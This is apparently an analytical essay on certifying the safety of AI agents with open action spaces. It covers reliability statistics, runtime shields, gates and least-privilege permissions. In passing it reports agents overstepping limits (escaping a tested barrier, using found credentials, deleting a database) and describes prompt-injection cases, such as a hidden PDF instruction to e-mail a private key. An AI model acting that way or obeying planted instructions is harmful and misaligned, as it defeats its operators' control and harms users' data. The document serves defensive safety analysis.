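Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI models lost their lead over coached debaters when held to roughly human message length and reply speed. The models normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, that number predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A cap on output can therefore reduce what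 a general model achieves without changing the model, much as an authority limit does for a servo. Even with the cap, the models were about as persuasive as the best-prepared humans.

### What a clean record supports

Many agents will run for long periods without causing harm, and their operators will want to treat this as evidence that they are safe. Statistics puts a limit on the inference. Suppose that each run fails with the same probability p and that the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

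(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n when n independent trials produce no failures. A million hours without a failure therefore supports a claim of at most about 3 failures per million hours. The true rate may be much lower, but the record alone doesn't show it.

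The rule also helps to interpret small tests. In AISI's experiment with seven models, five took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. Even if we treat the five as one system, the upper bound on their rate is about 3/44, or 7 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had a measured rate of 3 percent in the same experiment, so the 44 runs don't show that the five models are safer.

It takes far more data to show that a disaster is rare. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. To show by this method that a driverless fleet does better, its operator would need about 250 million miles without a death. Showing that an airliner meets its one-in-a-billion limit would take three billion flight hours without a disaster, or about 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

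Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that more sophisticated statistics can't avoid this problem. Some engineers had hoped to extrapolate from the declining rate at which testers found bugs, but these models also needed too much testing. Others had proposed running several separately written versions of a program, so that the others could outvote a version that made a mistake. That gives a very low failure rate only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do at such low rates would also take far too much testing.

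Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. If someone starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A million hours without failure thus gives an even chance of another million, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of another billion. Anyone more confident than this must have evidence from outside the record.

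For airliners, much of that evidence comes from the analysis that certification requires, and flight experience then tests whether engineers missed something. Even without the accident, the 28 million flight hours behind the Qantas estimate could have supported an upper limit of only about 1 in 10 million per hour.

Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that reliability calculations are practical only when few components interact and engineers can model those interactions simply. An agent that can use any program on a computer and contact other computers is a poor candidate for such a calculation.

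### When the trials change

The rule of three assumes that future runs are like past ones. This assumption is often easier to justify for physical systems, because their behaviour changes smoothly. If an aircraft responds safely to elevator movements of 4 and 6 degrees at a given speed, an engineer with a good model of the aircraft can usually predict what 5 degrees will do. Engineers can't interpolate between program commands in this way, because changing one character in a command can make it delete a different folder.

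A new action can therefore fall outside the record even when it looks familiar. Suppose an agent has completed n runs without harm, and a share q of its future runs will include some action unlike any in the record. The record limits the failure rate only for the familiar runs. If nothing is known about the others, the overall bound is

(1 − q) × 3/n + q

The second term soon dominates. After a million clean runs, the bounds are as follows.

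| Share of future runs with an unfamiliar action | Upper bound on harmful runs per million |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 100 |
| 1 in 100 | About 10,000 |

The bound is high because nobody has evidence about unfamiliar actions. Most of them will probably be harmless, so the bound is not a forecast. Analysis can supply some of the missing evidence. If a reviewer showed that at most 1 in 1,000 unfamiliar actions would cause harm, the bound in the last row would fall from about 10,000 per million to about 13 per million.

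Operators can also estimate how often something unfamiliar will happen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method for this during and after the Second World War. An analyst sorts each run in a log by the kind of action it involved, counts the kinds that appear only once, and divides that count by the total number of runs to estimate the chance that the next run will involve a new kind of action. The estimate still assumes stable conditions, so it stops applying when someone installs a tool, supplies a password or replaces the model.

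The record of a machine with fixed actuators also becomes a less reliable guide whenever people change the machine. The long record of earlier 737s included no flights with MCAS, and Knight Capital's router traded for seven years after engineers broke its Power Peg code without ever running the broken code. A change of surroundings can also make a record less reliable. Waymo's advantage over human drivers was about half as large in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so an insurer that relied on the Phoenix figure would have underpriced the risk in San Francisco.

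In these cases, people can at least tell when the record stops applying, such as when a manufacturer modifies an aircraft or a company starts operating in a new city. But an agent can change what it is able to do during a task, by downloading a library or using a password it finds in a file. Its operator may not notice and may keep adding runs to a safety record that no longer describes the system.

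Two other assumptions are weaker for agents. The first is that hazards don't target a machine's weaknesses, which is true of bad weather and cars. People who plant instructions in web pages look for whatever an agent handles badly, and they can repeat an attack that works. The second is that runs are independent, which may not hold for agents. When agents share their discoveries, as OpenAI's did, hundreds of runs become closer to a single trial, so counting each agent separately overstates the evidence.

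### Records that still help

Experience is still useful for the many agents that have only narrow tools, because the rule of three works for them much as it does for other machines. If the online shop's refund agent still has only its original three tools, then 300,000 correct decisions on ordinary orders support an error rate of at most 1 in 100,000. Replacing the model would restart the count, but it wouldn't raise the most the shop can lose.

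Malware is a better comparison than autopilots for agents with open means. Its record shows how quickly a program can spread, how long defenders take to respond and which weaknesses attackers reuse. The Morris worm guessed obvious passwords, and in 2026 WorkOS still had a predictable login on an application exposed to the internet. Spafford warned in 1988 that many services on a machine shared one account, so someone who abused one service might be able to abuse many. He recommended separate accounts with only the permissions each service needed. OpenAI's agents could leave one another notes because they shared a login. This favours the normal-technology view, since following old advice would have removed some of the weaknesses in the recent cases.

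The record of malware is less reassuring about how much harm to expect. NotPetya did its damage in an attack lasting about two days, and several quiet years beforehand would have been little help in predicting its size. When one event can do more damage than many ordinary ones combined, the average of past losses can be far below the losses to expect until such an event occurs. People also invented malware's methods, so its record may understate what a program can do when it finds methods itself.

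Delegating work to people is the closest comparison for general ability. A company gives its system administrators shells, passwords and authority over important data, and nobody can list everything they might do. Companies routinely accept this, but they divide responsibilities, require a second signature for large payments, keep logs and check references, and employees know they can lose their jobs or go to prison. An open action space is therefore tolerable when its user is reasonably trustworthy and other people can notice and correct mistakes.

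Some of these protections apply to agents, but others depend on facts about people. An employee works slowly enough for a colleague to notice something odd, whereas PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. A court can't deter a model the way it deters a person. Employees also differ from one another. If one bookkeeper in a thousand would steal when given the chance, a firm with a thousand bookkeepers should expect about one thief. A firm that runs a thousand copies of the same model may find that none of them misuses its access, or that the same circumstances lead hundreds to do so at once.

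## Can an open action space be given a certified limit?

A firm that runs many copies of one model needs a limit that holds whatever the model does. Aircraft have such limits because engineers know what each input does. Researchers have tried to give agents similar limits by placing a checker between the model and its tools. Some of these checkers come with guarantees, even numerical ones, but only after someone has replaced the open action space with a closed one.

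### A finite list of actions

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, would let a model propose anything while ordinary software decides what to execute. They build the decision on a *finite action calculus*, which has four parts:

F = (A, T, P, σ)

A is a finite list of action types, such as "read document" or "send e-mail". T specifies what kind of value each argument can take. P contains the conditions the rules may refer to. The function σ takes an action, its arguments and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny".

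The model proposes an action in this format. A checker that contains no language model then evaluates σ, using facts such as who the user is and how confidential the data are. If the result is "allow", a trusted program, rather than the model, writes the real tool call from the proposal.

Suppose a research assistant reads a PDF in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to e-mail out the user's private key. The model may follow the instruction and propose the e-mail. The checker doesn't need to recognise the attack to deny the e-mail, because the key is labelled "confidential" and nobody has approved its release.

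Bhattarai and Vu guarantee that no model output can execute an action outside A, or one that σ denies, provided that σ is correct and every action must pass through it. Like an elevator's mechanical stops, the limit doesn't depend on the controller. But the theorem is close to being true by definition, so nearly all the safety comes from the rules that people write. If σ allows refunds of any size, the guarantee doesn't prevent a ruinous one.

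Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that their design prevents unauthorised actions but not harm done through authorised ones. An agent with permission to send e-mail can still send a damaging e-mail. MCAS and Knight Capital's router would both have passed an authorisation check, since each did its damage with the one kind of action it was built to take.

They also say the list can grow to cover any legitimate use but "cannot include unbounded, free-form execution". This rules out a shell from the start, which they regard as an advantage of the design.

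### Calculating a worst case from logs

An operator can't tell from a list of permitted actions how likely those actions are to end in harm. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, use an agent's logs to calculate an upper bound on that probability. They treat the language model as an unknown controller and put a runtime shield between it and its tools.

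An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent can write to the production folder" or "an irreversible call has happened". Each combination of answers is a state, so four facts give 16 states. The actions are types of tool call, including HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person. The shield D lists the actions allowed in each state, and HALT is always allowed.

This turns the agent's situation into a table with one row for each pair of a state and an action. A row holds the probabilities of the states that may come next, P(s′ | s, a). If engineers knew these probabilities, they could find the worst case by working backwards from the end of the task. Let Vₜ(s) be the highest probability of reaching harm from state s with t steps left. It is 1 if harm has already happened and 0 if the agent has halted. In every other state,

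Vₜ(s) = max over a in D(s) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₜ₋₁(s′)

The calculation uses a maximum in place of the model's actual choices, which means assuming that the controller always picks the permitted action most likely to end in harm. The result therefore holds for a careless model, a hostile one and any model that later replaces them. Baheri and Wei prove that no controller behind the shield can have a higher probability of harm, even if it remembers the whole transcript or chooses at random.

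In practice nobody knows the probabilities, so the method estimates them from the logs and puts a margin around each estimate. The engineer has to list the k possible outcomes of each action in each state. They also have to fix n, the number of observations for each row, before looking at the logs, because an agent's early results influence what it tries later. If a row has too few observations, the calculation assumes the worst outcome listed for that row.

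With R rows and an accepted probability δ that the logs are misleading, the margin, or radius, is

β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2ᵏ − 2) × R / δ ) )

The radius β limits the sum of the errors across all the outcomes in a row. Moving one percentage point of probability from a safe outcome to a harmful one creates an error of one point in each, or two in total. The probability of harm is therefore at most β/2 above its estimate.

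Baheri and Wei then repeat the backward calculation using the most dangerous probabilities within the margins. If the result exceeds the operator's target, their software removes permitted actions one at a time, favouring removals that reduce the risk most while interfering least with the task. A shield that allows only HALT always meets the target, so the search can't fail, though it may leave the agent useless.

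### A worked example

Suppose the table has 100 rows and the operator wants 95 percent confidence, so δ is 0.05. One permitted action has two possible outcomes, harmless and harmful. It caused harm in 1 percent of 10,000 logged uses. The radius is

β = √( (2/10,000) × ln(2 × 100 / 0.05) ) = √( 0.0002 × 8.29 ) ≈ 0.041

Half of this is about 2 percentage points, so the worst case is about 3 percent per step. If the agent takes the action ten times, the probability of harm is at most

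1 − (1 − 0.0304)¹⁰ ≈ 27%

More data reduces the margin, but not the underlying risk.

| Observations | Radius | Worst case per step | Worst case over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.041 | 3.0% | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0041 | 1.2% | 11% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.0% | 9.6% |

The radius grows slowly as the required confidence rises, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Reducing δ, the chance of misleading logs, from 5 percent to one in a billion raises the first radius only from 0.041 to 0.072.

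Certifying a very small risk takes a very large number of observations. Even if the action had never caused harm in 10,000 uses, the worst case would still be about 2 percent per step. The rule of three gives 0.03 percent for the same record. Part of the gap comes from covering 100 rows at once, but most of it arises because the formula doesn't account for how rare the harm is. To certify a risk of one in a million per step this way, the operator would need about four trillion harmless observations. A very low certified risk therefore has to come mainly from knowing that an action can't cause harm.

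### The shield in tests

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a small grid, where they knew the true probabilities. The agent had to cross the grid without entering a forbidden block in the middle, and its moves sometimes slipped. From 12,000 logged episodes, the method certified a risk of at most 7.2 percent over 16 steps. That bound was loose, since the true worst case was 0.9 percent. They repeated the test with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified bound. The shield forbade 50.5 percent of the state-action pairs.

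They then built a file-system sandbox with four yes-or-no facts and six actions: read, change permissions, write, delete, send and HALT. That makes 96 state-action pairs. The agent's task was to edit a production file after getting confirmation. It could do harm by giving itself write access before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending.

The logs came from a scripted agent that had never performed either sequence. A simpler method assumed the logged frequencies were exact, so it treated these unseen sequences as impossible. It certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and an adversarial controller then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield treats the outcome of an unseen action as unknown and blocks the action if any listed outcome could lead to harm. It forbade 4 of the 96 pairs (4.2 percent).

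Finally, they put seven controllers behind this shield without adjusting it. One was the scripted agent. The others were three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, each at two settings for randomness. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of them a file contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Four of the seven show the range of results, with the number of parameters in brackets:

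| Controller | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Successful without shield | Successful with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the 1,050 shielded episodes ended in harm. By the rule of three, the average rate of harm is below about 0.29 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Without the shield, the largest model did harm only when it met a planted instruction. The shield blocked the resulting deletions and left the model's success rate unchanged.

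The middle model did better with the shield than without it. It tended to change permissions before requesting confirmation. When the shield blocked the change and required another choice, the model requested confirmation. The smallest model kept proposing the same forbidden call until the shield halted it, so it was safe but achieved nothing.

The results are encouraging, but the test was small. The researchers designed the environment themselves, and the models they tested are far weaker than the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The certificate is meant to cover stronger models too, but a stronger model is more likely to find a route to harm that the engineer's description leaves out.

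The certified risk in the sandbox was 0.00 to two decimal places. The logs alone couldn't have produced such a low figure, because with the 4,000 observations per row that the method used, the radius for a row with two outcomes would be about 0.06. The figure must have come largely from the engineer's lists of outcomes, which left the permitted actions no route to harm. Baheri and Wei state that omitting a possible outcome from these lists breaks the guarantee.

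### What the certificate assumes

The certificate also requires the chosen facts to capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. When Baheri and Wei deleted the fact about confirmation, a statistical test found a problem in four of the seven rows it could check. Such a test can reveal that a set of facts is incomplete, but can't prove that it is complete. An engineer can allow for some incompleteness by declaring a tolerance η, which raises the bound by up to Tη/2 over T steps. A tolerance of 0.02 over ten steps adds up to 10 percentage points.

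A further assumption is that HALT is always safe. This is reasonable if every permitted action finishes before the next begins. It fails if the agent has left a program running or stopped halfway through moving a database.

The method also assumes that the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever model takes it. This is true of a file system, provided that the table records details such as which folder the agent is deleting from. But people respond differently to a more persuasive model, so it can achieve more with "send e-mail" than an operator would predict from its predecessor's logs, and no short list of message types captures the difference. An operator can therefore swap models without recalculating when the actions affect only software of this kind, but not when they include free text addressed to people.

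### "Run any command"

Suppose the engineer adds one more action type, "run any command". Its list of outcomes has to include every state in the table, because some command could lead to each of them. The action may have caused harm in only one of 10,000 logged uses, but that rate depends on the commands that earlier models chose. Another controller could choose a destructive command every time. The action therefore has no single probability of harm, and in the worst case harm is certain. Either the shield has to block the action, or the engineer has to split it into narrower ones.

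Splitting works for commands with a narrow effect, such as listing the files in one folder, but it works badly for the central task of a coding agent. The command "run the tests" has a broad effect because it executes code that the agent has just written. An agent that can edit a program and then run its tests can run almost anything, as it could with the earlier menu of only three calls. A finite list of actions is closed only if none of them can interpret new instructions.

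An engineer can instead leave the commands unrestricted but confine their effects. The agent might work on copies of the files, on a computer with no network connection or passwords, and deliver only a proposed change for a person to review. Any program can run there, but the table needs to cover only what can leave the computer. The rule for aircraft brakes similarly limits the stopping distance without listing every cause of failure.

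The safety claim then depends on the isolation, which needs its own evidence. OpenAI's agents got through a barrier that the company had tested. If the isolation fails, the agent's actions no longer match any row in the table, so the certified probability no longer applies.

Baheri and Wei's method can therefore certify a closed set of actions, or a closed set of effects when the actions are open, but it can't give a useful numerical limit for a shell with an open network connection.

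### Rules that a gate can enforce

Even with a closed list of actions, there are some rules that no checker can enforce in advance. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers a gate that must decide whether to allow each irreversible action before it happens, and must never interfere with an agent that obeys the policy. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a policy only if the policy is a *safety property* whose violations the gate can recognise.

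A safety property is a rule that can only be broken at a definite moment, so the record up to that moment proves the breach. An example is "Never transfer more than £500 to one recipient in a day." The gate can enforce this rule by keeping a running daily total for each recipient. Knight Capital's router lacked this kind of check.

"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation could still come later. The gate can't reverse a payment once the agent has made it, and blocking the payment interferes with an agent that was going to confirm it. The gate could enforce a stricter rule by blocking all other actions until the agent confirms the payment, but it couldn't make the agent send the confirmation. Gates are therefore better at preventing bad actions than at making sure an agent finishes what it started.

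The gate must be able to recognise violations, which rules out some limits. Software can add up payments exactly, but it can't determine with certainty whether an e-mail contains personal information. Developers usually leave that decision to a judge, often another language model. Ray's theorem applies only where the gate receives correct answers. With a fallible judge, developers have to trade missed violations against wrongly blocked actions.

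The rules can also be too complicated to check. Ray shows that if a rule language has two counters that can rise and fall, and lets rules test whether a counter is zero, no program can determine for every set of rules whether it will ever block anything. The check is possible in a more restricted language where counters only rise, which can still express spending caps and rules such as "send nothing after the user withdraws access". Developers who want to verify a gate therefore have a reason to keep its rules simple as well as its list of actions short.

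### Is the action space defined at development?

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. He thinks methods that depend on observing the state of the environment are impractical for catastrophic risks, because nobody can list the facts that would warn of a catastrophe. "In contrast," he writes, "the action space is well-defined at development". His doubt about observing the environment is a serious objection to extending Baheri and Wei's table beyond a file system.

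On his account, developers can exclude actions that are dangerous by themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining danger comes from long sequences of harmless-looking actions. A regulator could allow sequences of T actions once there was enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carried very low risk.

Osogami's claim about the action space is true of the online shop's refund agent with its original three tools, but not of an agent with a shell, except in the sense that developers know the agent will send strings of text. Live-SWE-agent wrote tools for itself in the middle of a task, so nobody could have reviewed them during development.

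A shell also makes the action count unreliable, because one call can start a script that performs thousands of operations. PocketOS lost its database and backups in a single call. Osogami suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world, but a script can perform any number of those too.

The evidence he asks for is hard to obtain even with a short list. Six tools that take no arguments allow 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, sequences of ten calls. A regulator couldn't establish by testing alone that all of them were safe, and would also need some analysis of how the actions combine.

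Osogami concedes that an agent is "not yet fit for deployment" if its action space is so open-ended that nobody can ensure the safety of its individual actions. His claim is therefore more useful as a condition for approval than as a description of existing agents. Coding agents with an unrestricted shell would fail that condition.

Limiting the number of steps still helps once the list is closed, because the certified risk grows with the length of the task. In the worked example, stopping after three steps instead of ten reduces the worst-case risk from 27 percent to about 9 percent.

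Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that existing shields require knowledge of how the environment behaves, which is unrealistic for language-model agents. They propose certifying an operating domain, as developers do for driverless cars, and setting three limits within it: the level of autonomy, the permitted tools and the number of steps before a checkpoint. These limits tighten when conditions get worse. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms, and the system cancels one visit because a clinical procedure is under way. The certificate is still only a plan, because they list estimating the probabilities from an agent's irregular records as an open problem.

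### Restrictions in use

Developers currently rely mostly on *least privilege*, the old security principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes several versions. Google's approach adjusts an agent's permissions to its current task and what the user wants. Amazon Web Services offers its existing permission system, which operates in the infrastructure outside the agent. In guidelines issued after use of the agent framework OpenClaw surged, a Chinese research academy and Tencent Cloud told organisations deploying agents to restrict permissions beforehand.

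Companies have usually assigned permissions by job role, because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions each time. The paper finds the approach feasible but not yet ready for deployment. It adds that an agent, however capable, can't misuse a credential it never received, but this is true only if the agent can't find that credential, or an equivalent one, elsewhere. OpenAI's agents used credentials they found on the public internet.

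The common standards are less precise. According to Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, the Model Context Protocol and Agent-to-Agent, a standard for communication between agents, provide authentication and only coarse permissions. Finer controls come mainly from research systems. Suppose a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the credential it receives only says "may send mail". The mail service can check the credential correctly and still let the agent send the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

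effects that the controls allow ⊆ effects that the user approved

Checking this requires an accurate description of what each tool can do, called an *effect contract*. If the contract omits an effect, the checker may let through something the user never approved. The contract also goes out of date if a tool starts forwarding data to another company while its name and arguments stay the same.

Limits that work separately can fail when an operator combines them. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that has permission to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two other agents, each with a limit of one. Both obey their limits, and the user ends up with two items. A shared record can prevent this if each agent has to reserve the purchase before making it. Retries are harder to control. After a timeout, an ordinary program sends the same request again, and the seller can recognise the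 duplicate. An agent may instead rewrite the order or try another shop, which makes the duplicate harder to recognise.

### The cost of restriction

The share of actions that a shield forbids is a poor measure of how much usefulness an agent loses. In Baheri and Wei's sandbox, a crude rule blocked any action that appeared in the logs fewer than ten times for a given state. The rule forbade 80.2 percent of the state-action pairs, yet a competent agent still succeeded 99 percent of the time because it had only one task and rarely needed the forbidden actions.

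A gate's effect on task success is easier to see when a fallible judge decides and the tasks vary. Ray ran an agent for 949 episodes with no gate, then again with a gate that used a small language model as the judge. The gate blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls, and the agent's success rate fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. A more lenient judge blocked 12 percent of calls and lowered the success rate only to 24.3 percent, but it prevented far fewer harmful outcomes.

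Bhattarai and Vu aim for their design to block fewer than 5 percent of legitimate actions and reduce task success by less than 10 percent. They haven't yet reported whether a working system meets these targets. Zhou and Zhang call for benchmarks that count wrongly rejected plans and interruptions to the user as well as violations.

Even good benchmarks would probably understate how much a short list of permitted actions limits an agent. They can include only tasks their designers thought of, and an engineer can add the actions for those tasks to the list. But developers give agents a shell largely for tasks that nobody anticipated.
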